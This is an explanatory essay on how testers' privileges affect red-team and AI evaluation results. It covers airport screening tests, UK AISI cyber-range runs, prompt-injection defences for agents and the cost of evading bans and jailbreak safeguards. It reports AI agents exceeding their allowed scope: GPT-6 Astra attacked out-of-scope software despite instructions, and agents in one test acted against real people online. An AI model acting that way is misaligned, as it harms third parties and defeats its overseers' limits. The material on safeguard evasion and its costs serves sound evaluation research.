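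ENISA also has a rule for "open samples", which resemble some of the privileges given to testers of AI. An open sample is a version of a product on which the laboratory can run its own test software or bypass some of the protections. A laboratory that uses one must score the attack twice. The first score covers what the laboratory did, plus up to 9 points for how closely the maker guards such samples. The second is an estimate of what the same attack would require from somebody who had only the ordinary product. Normally the lower score counts.

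Suppose an expert develops an attack in three weeks using an open sample, for a total score of 25. He estimates that without the sample he would have needed two months and several dozen cards, for a score of 24. The lower score counts, so the card falls in the class below the one that starts at 25. This rule is sound because a real attacker would also take the easier route, and ENISA points out that he might steal a sample or get one from an accomplice.

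An exception applies to attacks that aren't practical without the sample. If the sample isn't public and the maker formally declares that users can't reach the same function on products in the field, the laboratory disregards the score obtained with the sample. This is reasonable if the declaration is true, but it relies heavily on the word of the company whose product is being tested.

### A worked example with probabilities

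Many results provide some evidence without being conclusive, and Bayes' rule shows how much each should change a reader's beliefs. The numbers here are all invented. A system is "weak" if a realistic attacker could breach it and "strong" if not, and we assume that the two are equally likely before the test.

| Testers' privileges | Chance of a breach if weak | Chance of a breach if strong | Probability of "weak" after a breach | Probability of "weak" after no breach |
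|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0 | 100% | 41% |
| Obtainable | 0.80 | 0.10 | 89% | 18% |
| Unobtainable | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |

We can check the middle row with a hypothetical set of 100 weak systems and 100 strong ones. Testers with obtainable privileges breach 80 of the weak systems and 10 of the strong ones, so 80 of the 90 breached systems are weak, or 89%. They don't breach the other 20 weak systems and 90 strong ones, so 20 of the 110 unbreached systems are weak, or 18%.

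Testers with obtainable privileges should rarely breach a strong system, because a realistic attacker could have had the same privileges. The 0.10 allows for the possibility that somebody wrongly judged the privilege to be obtainable, or that the testers are more skilled than any attacker in the threat model. The zero in the top row assumes that testers without privileges never have such an advantage in skill, which is probably too generous. If they would breach 2 strong systems in 100, a breach without privileges would make the probability of "weak" 94% rather than 100%.

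From the top row to the bottom, a breach becomes weaker evidence that the system is weak, and no breach becomes stronger evidence that it is strong. Testers with unobtainable privileges breach most strong systems too, so a breach raises the probability that the system is weak only from 50% to 61%. If they fail, the system is very likely strong. Testers without privileges usually fail even against weak systems, so no breach lowers the probability that the system is weak only to 41%.

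With these numbers, the test is by far the most useful when the testers have obtainable privileges. Suppose the owner calls a system weak after a breach and strong after no breach. He would be wrong 15% of the time if the testers had obtainable privileges. He would be wrong 35% of the time if they had none, because they would miss too many weak systems, and about 33% of the time if they had unobtainable ones, because they would breach too many strong systems.

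The pattern in the table has exceptions. A privilege that mostly saves time may help testers a great deal against weak systems and hardly at all against strong ones. Suppose it raises the chance of a breach from 0.30 to 0.80 if the system is weak, but only from 0.02 to 0.04 if it is strong. A breach then makes it 95% probable that the system is weak, slightly more than the 94% without the privilege, and the absence of a breach is also better evidence that the system is strong. Owners should look for privileges like this.

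The starting probability also matters. If only one system in ten is weak, a breach with obtainable privileges raises the probability that the system is weak from 10% to 47%, so it is still slightly more likely to be strong. An owner with good reason to trust his defences may therefore remain unsure after a breach that would convince an owner who started at 50%.

### Why success rates under different privileges cannot be ranked

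AI evaluators often report an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained a harmful answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence often doesn't support comparing systems by these rates, such as calling a system with a 12% rate safer than one with a 40% rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat each reported rate as an estimate of a probability of success. That probability depends on a threat model with three parts: the definition of success, the mix of requests that attackers would make, and the conditions of the attack, including the attackers' resources and information. If two tests differ in any of these, their rates estimate different quantities. Before comparing the rates, a reader needs to know that the two quantities are worth comparing and that each rate measures its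 own quantity accurately. They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

One of their examples is a study by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates of 0.89 for its own attack method and 0.31 for a rival's on the same AI model. The researchers judged one response per request for the rival method, but for their own they collected 392 responses and picked the most promising. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better, because one had far more chances than the other.

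Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They took 160 requests from another published comparison and gave them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, which had looked like one of the safest models in that comparison. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once within 50 attempts. The original comparison reported an 88% success rate for its best specialised attack. The two studies judged success differently, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but the results suggest that repetition accounted for much of the success that had seemed to come from ingenuity.

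A privilege can have the same effect as those extra attempts. If an AI company bans outsiders after five suspicious requests, and each request has a 1% chance of success, an outsider has about a 5% chance of getting at least one harmful answer before the ban. Testers whose accounts the company has agreed not to close could make 392 attempts and have a 98% chance against the same classifiers. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss only attacks made through ordinary requests, not those that need fine-tuning or access to a model's internal parameters, but their reasoning extends easily to such privileges, which are also part of the test conditions.

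Suppose testers without privileges succeed 12% of the time against system A, and testers with waived bans and design documents succeed 40% of the time against system B. These results are consistent with testers without privileges succeeding only 2% of the time against B, and with privileged testers succeeding 90% of the time against A. A larger sample wouldn't help, since it would only give more precise estimates of two rates that aren't comparable.

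If testers with extra privileges break system A 5% of the time, and testers without them break system B 30% of the time, A appears to be safer, because it had the lower rate on the harder test. B's 30% is roughly a minimum for what attackers without privileges can achieve against it. The comparison still depends on how good A's testers were, since a better team with the same privileges might have broken A more than 5% of the time. If A's testers had instead had fewer privileges than B's, A's lower rate would not show which system was safer.

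Even when two teams have identical privileges, their rates can mislead, because a person or an automated judge has to decide which answers count as harmful. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems each give harmful answers exactly half the time, and an automated judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the judge undercounts harmful answers from one system and overcounts them from the other, so the expected rates are 46% and 60%. Different privileges could add to this problem if they change the kind of answers testers get. For example, an attack that confuses the model might produce nonsense that the judge mistakes for real help.

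Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their criticism to red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to find an example of undesirable behaviour rather than to compare rates. A single breach can provide that example whatever privileges the testers had, as long as their report lists those privileges.

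## When testers with privileges break in

When testers break in with help, the system's owner often objects that they knew too much. John Pistole, then head of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), did so in March 2013, after the agency's own red team had found problems with airport screening. He told a House hearing that the testers were "super-terrorists". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Red Team agents use disguises, ingenuity to expose TSA vulnerabilities*, he said they knew exactly what the technology could do and what the protocols were, and could devise and conceal items in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could.

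Pistole was complaining about two different things. The testers' knowledge of the protocols and the technology is a privilege if the agency gave it to them. Their ability to make and hide things is a skill they bring with them, so the question is whether any attacker in the threat model is as good at it.

In the same month, a TSA official wrote that the agency's testers often made their tests "as difficult as possible". An agency that tests this way can fairly say that the results don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would get through, but the difficulty doesn't justify ignoring the weaknesses it was looking for.

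### The airport tests of 2013 and 2015

In June 2015, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported for ABC News that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests (*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). They credited the tests to "Homeland Security Red Teams" and repeated Pistole's remark from 2013, so a reader would naturally have concluded that the super-terrorists he described had beaten the screeners again.

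In fact, the tests were carried out by auditors working for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who oversees TSA but is not part of it. The confusion arose because Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, had used the term "Red Team" in a news release about the tests. The Los Angeles Times explained this in a correction, but the article underneath still calls the testers the Red Team.

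John Roth, the inspector general, told a Senate committee a week later that his testers had no "specialized background or training in this kind of work". Homeland Security officials had implied the opposite to play down the results, according to The Washington Times (2015). Roth's written testimony that November, *TSA* (2015), added that the auditors had no "special knowledge" either. They had run multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners, with consistent results at every one.

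On this evidence, Pistole's objection does not apply to the 2015 tests, though one passage in Roth's testimony leaves a small doubt. Arguing for his office's right to see government records, Roth wrote that the review had been possible only because his auditors had "unfettered access to the information we needed". He did not say whether the people who went through the checkpoints had seen any of this information first. An auditor who has read the screening procedures knows more than most passengers. But Roth's denial covered knowledge as well as training, and he made it to a committee that had the classified report and could have contradicted him.

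Like other authorised testers, the auditors didn't have to fear prosecution, but this wouldn't have made a hidden weapon any harder for a scanner to detect.

The figure of 67 out of 70 is less certain than the identity of the testers. TSA classifies the results, and Roth would say publicly only that they were "disappointing and troubling". The number comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. If it is right, the screening looks poor even after a large discount for inside knowledge. If the auditors had known the protocols after all, and this had doubled their success rate, they would still have got through about 48% of the time without that knowledge.

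Defense Daily quotes Roth as saying that TSA's own covert tests had produced similar results. If insiders and untrained auditors breach a checkpoint about equally often, inside knowledge can't be making much difference. The comparison is rough because the rates are secret and TSA ran several kinds of test.

In some of TSA's tests, it was the screeners who had knowledge they should not have had. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* discusses a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. At 40 airports, screeners found fewer prohibited items when outside contractors ran the tests than when local TSA staff had run them. TSA officials conceded that the earlier results had probably overstated the screeners' performance. One smaller airport had trouble finding local staff whom the screeners would not recognise.

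TSA's leaders did not rely on the objection for long. Roth (2016) reported in *Frustrated Travelers* that the agency drew up 22 major corrective actions after the 2015 tests, although 21 were still open a year later. The agency probably would not have needed so many corrective actions if the testers had been at fault.

### Questions that can settle the objection

An owner who says the testers knew too much should first find out whether the breach used what they knew. Testers given a network plan may still get in by a route that any outsider could have found. The simplest check is to cross out every step in their log that depended on the plan and see whether the remaining steps still lead to the goal. If they do, the result counts as a breach without the privilege.

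Unintended privileges mattered a great deal in a test that UK AISI published in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had OpenAI's models attack it without human help. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

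The models were given this privilege unintentionally, and it spared them from having to break through the outer machines. UK AISI therefore describes the runs as starting from "assumed compromise". The runs are good evidence of what the models can do once inside, since the models still had no login credentials, but they don't show that the models could have got in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same extra access, so the access was not enough by itself. UK AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version.

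If the breach did depend on the privilege, the owner should ask whether an insider, a former employee or a patient observer could have supplied it. Every current and former airport screener knows some of the protocols, and the roughly 1.8 million people who passed through TSA checkpoints each day in 2015 could watch the screeners work. It is harder to learn the limits of the machines by watching from the queue.

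Hostile insiders are a realistic worry at airports, although a baggage handler may not know how a scanner works. Roth's office arranged a check of more than 900,000 airport workers with access to secure areas against a government terrorism database. The check found 73 workers with terrorism-related codes and active credentials, though a code does not prove that somebody is dangerous.

Attackers can also rely on other people's skill. Pistole doubted that even the best terrorists could make what his testers made, but the person who carries a device doesn't have to have built it. Roth points out that Al Qaeda supplied a sophisticated device to the man who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009.

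It also matters whether the attack would have worked without the privilege, only more slowly. Somebody attacking a website can often make up for missing information by trial and error, because most failed attempts have few consequences. A person caught at a checkpoint with a weapon probably won't get a second chance, so inside knowledge helps him more. This makes Pistole's objection stronger than the same objection from a bank.

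The objection is valid when the breach depended on the privilege and no attacker in the threat model could get that privilege or break in without it. Common Criteria calls such a weakness a residual vulnerability. The owner should review it again whenever the threat model changes.

### The case for realistic threat models

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) have a similar complaint about AI red teaming in general. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, a paper from Scale AI, they argue that researchers should concentrate on what real attackers might do. They want each study to justify its threat model, including how many attackers there are and whether they can keep querying the model. In their view, an attack on a hosted model is unrealistic if it needs unlimited queries and makes no effort to disguise its purpose, because the provider could ban the user or fix the weakness.

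Research on image recognition is a cautionary example. For more than a decade, researchers have studied attackers who may change a picture only by an imperceptibly small amount. This threat model is easy to state mathematically, and nobody has built a complete defence against it. But real attackers can change a picture as much as they like, and most of them can't see inside the system they are attacking.

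Realism can also justify giving testers more privileges. Wang and colleagues would let testers fine-tune any model whose internal parameters attackers have. They also want testers to hold long conversations with chatbots, since models trained to resist a single harmful message often fail to resist several. A company that takes privileges away from testers for the sake of realism should be ready to grant others for the same reason.

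Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that we can infer little about risk from a model's success on a harmful task without also estimating how often attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. Attackers are more likely to adopt an AI tool if it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, requires little expertise or helps them evade defences.

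Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the image research that began with a 2013 paper. That paper has more than 18,000 citations, yet they know of no documented case in which criminals used the kind of altered image it described to do harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to do something simpler, such as wearing a mask. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also note that the FBI saw no marked rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, although AI models can write persuasive phishing emails. They admit that attackers may just have been slow to adopt the technology.

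This argument is useful for deciding which breaches to fix first. An owner with ten to fix should start with the ones that attackers would find worthwhile, and the red team's success doesn't show which those are. The argument is a weaker reason to ignore a breach altogether, because attackers who prefer an easy route today may try a harder one after the owner has closed the easy one.

Evidence that attackers aren't using something also goes out of date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote in early 2025. In late 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentioned that an AI-powered hack had taken some of the British welfare department's online services down for days. The incident shows why owners need to keep checking the assumption, though a single case doesn't refute Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument.

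A realistic test must also be based on evidence about threats. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that one of the two TSA offices running covert tests used the agency's risk assessments to guide its testing, while the other relied largely on its staff's professional judgment. GAO concluded that TSA had limited assurance that the second office was testing for the most likely threats.

### Tests with a defence switched off

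Roth emphasised that his auditors had tested the checkpoint as a whole, not its separate parts. Bank testers do much the same, and Norges Bank forbids the control team from switching off security controls. Evaluators of AI models often switch such controls off.

UK AISI published such a test in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the Institute gave OpenAI's models a security test to carry out in a simulation, and examined whether they attacked software outside its scope. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of activity.

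These rates describe how the models behaved in that simulation without the classifiers. If all the classifiers do is block, switching them on could only lower the rates, but these results don't show by how much. Suppose they would have stopped 90% of GPT-6 Astra's attacks and 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rates would then have been about 2.9% and 3.2%, making the older model look slightly worse.

The 90% and 50% are made up, but they are consistent with the published figures. The test therefore shows that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope software more often than its predecessor when there was no classifier to block it, but not that the product OpenAI sells is more dangerous than the previous one.

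By contrast, OpenAI reports that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but both findings can be true because OpenAI was describing restrictions in general, while UK AISI was describing one kind of attack in one kind of setting.

Small changes to the setting could change the results considerably. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still completed attacks occasionally. The model also often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, so the simulation lacked that defence as well as the classifiers. UK AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs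 of a simulation and changed its behaviour.

Ordinary customers don't get a model without classifiers, but some people do run one, including UK AISI. In July 2026, it ran a security challenge 122 times across several models. UK AISI later disclosed that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that neither model was commercially available in the configuration tested. That may reassure customers, but it doesn't help the people the agents targeted, who were affected by the test configuration.

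The Zero Energy models also ran without their safeguards. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that the Institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter protections. That is a fair answer about OpenAI's product, but it is less useful to a company worried about its own network, because an attacker can choose a different model. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, to reach similar capabilities during 2027, after which an attacker may not need to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

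The simulated network also had no person or AI responding to alarms, though its machines had automated protection. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which would have given a security team plenty of time to notice something. The water utility in CISA's test cut off its intruders within about twenty minutes. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh warns that the result is not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that it could evade a capable security team.

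Some of Zero Energy's errors may understate the risk, though, so it would be wrong to call it a conservative test. Haigh observes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and UK AISI says a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

### What an agent's defence would permit

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by making payments. Instructions planted in a document the agent reads may mislead it into doing something its user never wanted. Developers therefore put a defence between the agent and its tools to allow or refuse each action the agent proposes.

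Researchers usually test such a defence by planting instructions and counting how often the attack succeeds. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ajar* that this count depends on the agent as well as the defence. If the agent ignores the planted instructions, it never proposes the harmful action, so the attack fails even if the defence would have allowed everything.

The testing tool, Ajar, submits actions directly to the defence, as if the agent had already been misled. In one task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The task requires changing the rent payment but not paying a stranger. Ajar submits both actions, along with others, at different stages of the task and records which ones the defence allows.

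Sharma and colleagues call the result "over-privilege leakage". (They use "privilege" for a permission that the agent holds, not for help given to a tester.) It is

leakage = total weight of the unneeded actions allowed ÷ total weight of the unneeded actions offered.

The weights run from 1, for a reversible action that affects only the user, to 27, for an irreversible one that affects money or other people. Suppose Ajar tests a defence with ten unneeded but harmless reads and one unneeded payment, with a total weight of 37. A defence that allows only the reads has a leakage of 10/37, or 27%, while one that allows only the payment has 27/37, or 73%. A defence could get zero leakage by refusing everything, so the researchers also measure how many of the necessary actions it allows.

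Researchers tested five defences on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark. Two of the defences had almost the same leakage, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed differed by 37 percentage points. The attack success rate did not predict leakage. Leakage also changed when a different model made the defence's decisions, and when the researchers asked the same questions again, so a single measurement shouldn't carry too much weight.

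High leakage is not itself a breach, because attackers may never want some of the actions that Ajar offers. Sharma and colleagues therefore also count how many of the benchmark's own attacks need only actions that the defence allows. In those cases, only the agent's judgement protects the user. A developer about to replace an agent's model would want to know this number, since the new model may be easier to mislead.

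### Why layers cannot simply be multiplied

Once testers have measured each layer separately, it is tempting to multiply the results. Suppose a model's refusal training lets through 10% of attacks, and a classifier, tested alone on the same attacks, lets through 30%. Multiplying gives 3%, but this is correct only if the two layers fail independently. The general formula is

share that passes both = share that passes the refusal training × share of those that also passes the classifier.

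The 30% is the share of all attacks that get past the classifier, but the formula requires the share among attacks that got past the refusal training. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the refusal training and 300 would get past the classifier alone. The separate tests don't show how many attacks are in both groups.

| Of the 100 attacks that pass the refusal training | Attacks that pass both layers | Joint rate |
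|---|---|---|
| The classifier stops all 100 | 0 | 0% |
| The classifier stops 70, as it would if the layers were independent | 30 | 3% |
| The classifier stops none | 100 | 10% |

In the bottom row, the classifier adds nothing against these attacks, even though it stopped 70% of them when tested alone. Wang and colleagues likewise write that there may be no benefit in having two safeguards if both miss the same harms. They recommend testing safeguards independently as well as in realistic conditions, because a strong one can hide a weakness in another.

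Layers are likely to miss the same attacks when they have something in common. A developer may train the model and the classifier on similar examples of harmful requests, so that a request unlike any of them gets past both. The error from assuming that layers fail independently also grows with the number of layers. Three layers that each let through 10% of attacks would together let through 0.1% if they were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same attacks.

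A layer may also be missing during an attack. Roth's auditors found "layers of security simply missing" at airports. If the classifier in the example were down a third of the time, the joint rate would be about 5.3% even with independent layers, because every attack that got past the refusal training then would succeed.

None of these percentages is the chance that the next attack will succeed. If 30 of 1,000 attacks get past both layers, someone who finds one of the 30 can keep using it until the owner notices.

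Testers can run both the refusal-trained model and the classifier on every attack, record what each would have done without blocking anything, and count the attacks that both would have missed. This works better than testing the classifier only on attacks that got past the refusal training, because there may be very few of those. If only ten get through and the classifier stops all ten, it might still miss as many as 26% of such attacks, since a classifier with that miss rate would stop all ten about 5% of the time. Testers can collect more attacks by using a model without refusals, but most of those would never have reached the classifier in the real system.

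## What it would cost a real attacker to get the privilege

Readers can sometimes judge whether an attacker could get a privilege without knowing how much time or money it would take. This is harder when testers were exempt from bans, because a real attacker who was banned would need a new account. The same test result supports different conclusions depending on whether getting that account takes five minutes or a week.

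Clymer and colleagues propose a way to estimate this burden on an attacker. They describe what a hypothetical developer could do and report no test of a real product, so their work is useful for its procedure, which measures safeguards by how much time they add to an attack. The developer counts the bans that each tester's attacks would have caused, converts them into hours and adds them to the time the tester spent. The developer therefore doesn't have to assume that the classifiers and the bans fail independently.

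### One test for the model and one for the accounts

The testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, which experts have chosen to represent what an attacker would need. Testers may take the requests in any order and word them as they like. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the same model's answer would be without safeguards).

During this main evaluation, the developer never closes a tester's account. Instead, it tells testers when it would have done so and adds time to their score. Clymer and colleagues reason that testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses, and that the results would be more volatile. The added time still gives testers a reason to avoid bans, as an outsider would.

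In this ban evaluation, a second red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get past the developer's identity checks, as a banned user would have to. Some routes to a new identity are illegal, so the testers can't use them, and experts adjust the estimate to account for this. Norges Bank's leg-up records list what each piece of help compensates for, while the ban evaluation estimates it in hours.

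This cost estimate is probably the least reliable number in the procedure. Someone already planning a serious crime won't hesitate to use another person's documents, so the cheapest routes may well be illegal ones, which the testers can't measure.

Testers also have the privilege of being able to spend all their time on requests, while a misuser needs time between requests to act on the answers. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to stop attacks it has noticed, so an attack might give the misuser only a few useful answers before it stops working. A tester could use the same attack to get the whole set of test requests answered in one afternoon. To correct for this, Clymer and colleagues propose updating the safeguards in the test after every three successful requests, or after 24 hours if that comes first. In their example, experts have judged that a novice wouldn't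 benefit from more than three answers a day.

Each tester's results give an evasion cost curve, which shows how many hours that tester needed to get a given number of requests answered. The developer combines the curves into a distribution and extrapolates beyond what the testers achieved. An average would hide the fastest attackers. If nine testers in ten need 66 hours and the tenth needs 6, the average is 60 hours, but one in ten attackers like them would get through in less than a day.

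### From hours to risk

An evasion cost of 60 hours may be prohibitive or trivial, depending on how patient the attacker is and how much work the model would save him. Clymer and colleagues therefore feed the curves into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds to what would happen anyway. The step that brings in the evasion cost is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

| Symbol | Meaning |
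|---|---|
| r | The number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered |
| Q | The number of harmful requests he gets through per hour if the model has no safeguards |
| E(r) | The total time he spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered |
| p_pre(t) | The probability that his attempt succeeds if he spends time t and the model has no safeguards |
| p_post(t) | The same probability if the model has safeguards |

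The term r/Q is the time an attacker would need to make r requests and do the work that goes with them if the model refused nothing. The equation compares two attackers who got the same answers and did the same work. One used an unprotected model and spent r/Q hours, while the other used the protected model and spent an additional E(r) hours on evasion. They have the same chance of success, so the safeguards only delayed the second attacker.

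The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are prepared to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates R once with p_post and once with p_none, the probability of success if nobody offers an AI assistant. The uplift is the first result minus the second.

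The paper's equation for the risk without an assistant appears to contain p_pre where it should have p_none. This is almost certainly a slip, because the list of symbols defines p_none for that case. With p_pre, the developer would be comparing a protected model with an unprotected one. Safeguards only add time, so the uplift could never be above zero, however weak the safeguards were.

### The same breach at three prices

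This invented example uses smaller numbers than Clymer and colleagues have in mind, since they count only attempts that last more than two weeks. A tester gets ten harmful requests answered. With an unprotected model, the ten requests and the other work would take 20 hours, so Q is 0.5 requests an hour. The tester spends another 20 hours evading the safeguards and would have lost eight accounts doing so.

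If a new account takes 5 hours to get, E(10) is 20 + 8 × 5 = 60 hours, and an attacker would need 80 hours in total. If an account takes 1 hour, E(10) is 28 hours and the total is 48. Leaving out the bans would give a total of 40 hours.

We can turn these totals into risk by assuming that the same work would take 60 hours without an AI model. We also assume that only attackers who finish can cause the harm, and that each of them has a 5% chance of doing so. Of 100 attackers a year, 60 give up if they haven't finished after 30 hours, 30 after 50 hours and 10 after 100 hours.

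| Situation | Total hours | Attackers who finish | Expected successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 60 | 10 | 0.5 | |
| Safeguards, 5 hours per account | 80 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Safeguards, 1 hour per account | 48 | 40 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Safeguards, bans ignored | 40 | 40 | 2 | 1.5 |
| No safeguards | 20 | 100 | 5 | 4.5 |

The testers did the same thing in all three rows with safeguards. If accounts take 5 hours to get, the testers' breach shows no added risk, because an attacker would finish sooner without the model. If accounts take 1 hour, the model quadruples the expected number of successful attacks.

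The total is 40 + 8c hours, where c is the number of hours each account takes. The 30 attackers who give up after 50 hours can therefore finish if c is 1.25 or less. The developer and its critics need to find out whether an account takes more or less time than that, without having to settle whether waiving bans was realistic in general.

The equation can also give a negative uplift. If the ten most patient attackers in the example had given up after 70 hours, the equation would have put the risk with the model below the risk without it, because the attack would have taken them 80 hours with the model and 60 without. In reality they would stop using the model, so an uplift below zero should count as zero.

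### What accounts and access sell for

Attackers can buy accounts as well as make them, so the relevant price is that of the cheapest way to get one. University of Cambridge researchers track what vendors charge for phone verification for fake accounts on more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. The university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price over a year as $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK.

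An account can cost more than its listed price because verification sometimes fails. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, the US average of $0.26 becomes about $1.24 per working account with the first vendor and $0.29 with the second. Neither price would deter a novice with a few hundred dollars. But these prices only cover passing a phone check. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that uses stricter identity checks, and give the US government's sign-in service, login.gov, as an example. An account behind such checks would presumably cost much more.

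Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) provides better evidence about AI accounts. The company accuses three other AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for training material, an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account. The developers got access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A new account replaced each one that Anthropic banned, so an exemption from bans would have helped these developers very little.

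The figures come from Anthropic, which was describing its competitors. The developers' requests looked harmless individually, and the pattern across many accounts revealed them. A novice who wants help with a weapon might set off a classifier on the first day. But he wouldn't need a company's resources to use such a network, because the large reseller mixed the developers' traffic with that of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closes one of the accounts, the reseller has to replace it, although it might drop a customer whose requests kept getting accounts closed.

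Buyers of resold access can't be sure they are getting the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to leading models without documenting where they get it. Of 24 access points examined at three of these services, eleven failed a test of whether they served the advertised model, and another three behaved noticeably differently from it. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

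If those 24 are typical, a buyer would need to pay for more than two on average to get one that clearly matches its description, and he may not be able to tell which one it is. This raises the real cost of access above the listed price. Zhang and colleagues scored the answers from some resold models as nearly twice as harmful as those from the official ones, and the answers from others as less harmful. A red team that buys access to imitate attackers might therefore breach a different model from the one it paid for, with different safeguards.

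Besides paying for accounts, the attacker has to find an attack that works, and the cost of finding one varies even more between products. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, ran the same automated search for universal attacks on four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the cost for those above $14,200.

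The last figure is a minimum for FAR.AI's method, which combined techniques others had already published. Someone with a new idea might pay far less. That figure is also less than half of what Clymer and colleagues' novice could have in the bank, so he could afford to keep searching for some time after FAR.AI stopped.

An attacker whom one model refuses can try another, as FAR.AI points out. This complicates the comparison with a world that has no AI assistant. If a rival's product gives the same help after $58 of searching, a breach of a better-protected product adds little to the total risk. But every developer could use this argument to excuse weak safeguards, so regulators at least should ask what the risk would be if all of them did.

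### Prices change after release

Evading the safeguards will probably take less effort after release than it did in pre-release testing, because many more people can attack the product and some will share what they find, even if they have no wish to misuse it themselves. A novice can then download a working attack instead of inventing one. Suppose a shared technique cuts the evasion time in the invented example from 20 hours to 2 and the bans from eight to one. Even if each replacement account takes 5 hours, E(10) is then 7 hours and the total is 27, so all 100 attackers finish and the same safeguards no longer make any difference.

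The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a scheme for rating attacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the scheme gives each attack one score for how easy it is to discover and another for how easy it is to use. ENISA's smartcard scoring makes a similar distinction. The Forum's scheme gives most weight to what the attacker gains over tools he could already get elsewhere.

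Accounts can become cheaper too. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, a ten-month study for which researchers bought 4,695 fraudulently registered Google accounts, found that prices across the market dropped by 30–40% as sellers found cheaper phone numbers. In the invented example, a drop of that size would cut the 5 hours for accounts to between 3 and 3.5, and the model would still add no risk. If a reseller replaced every closed account for free, that figure would fall close to zero.

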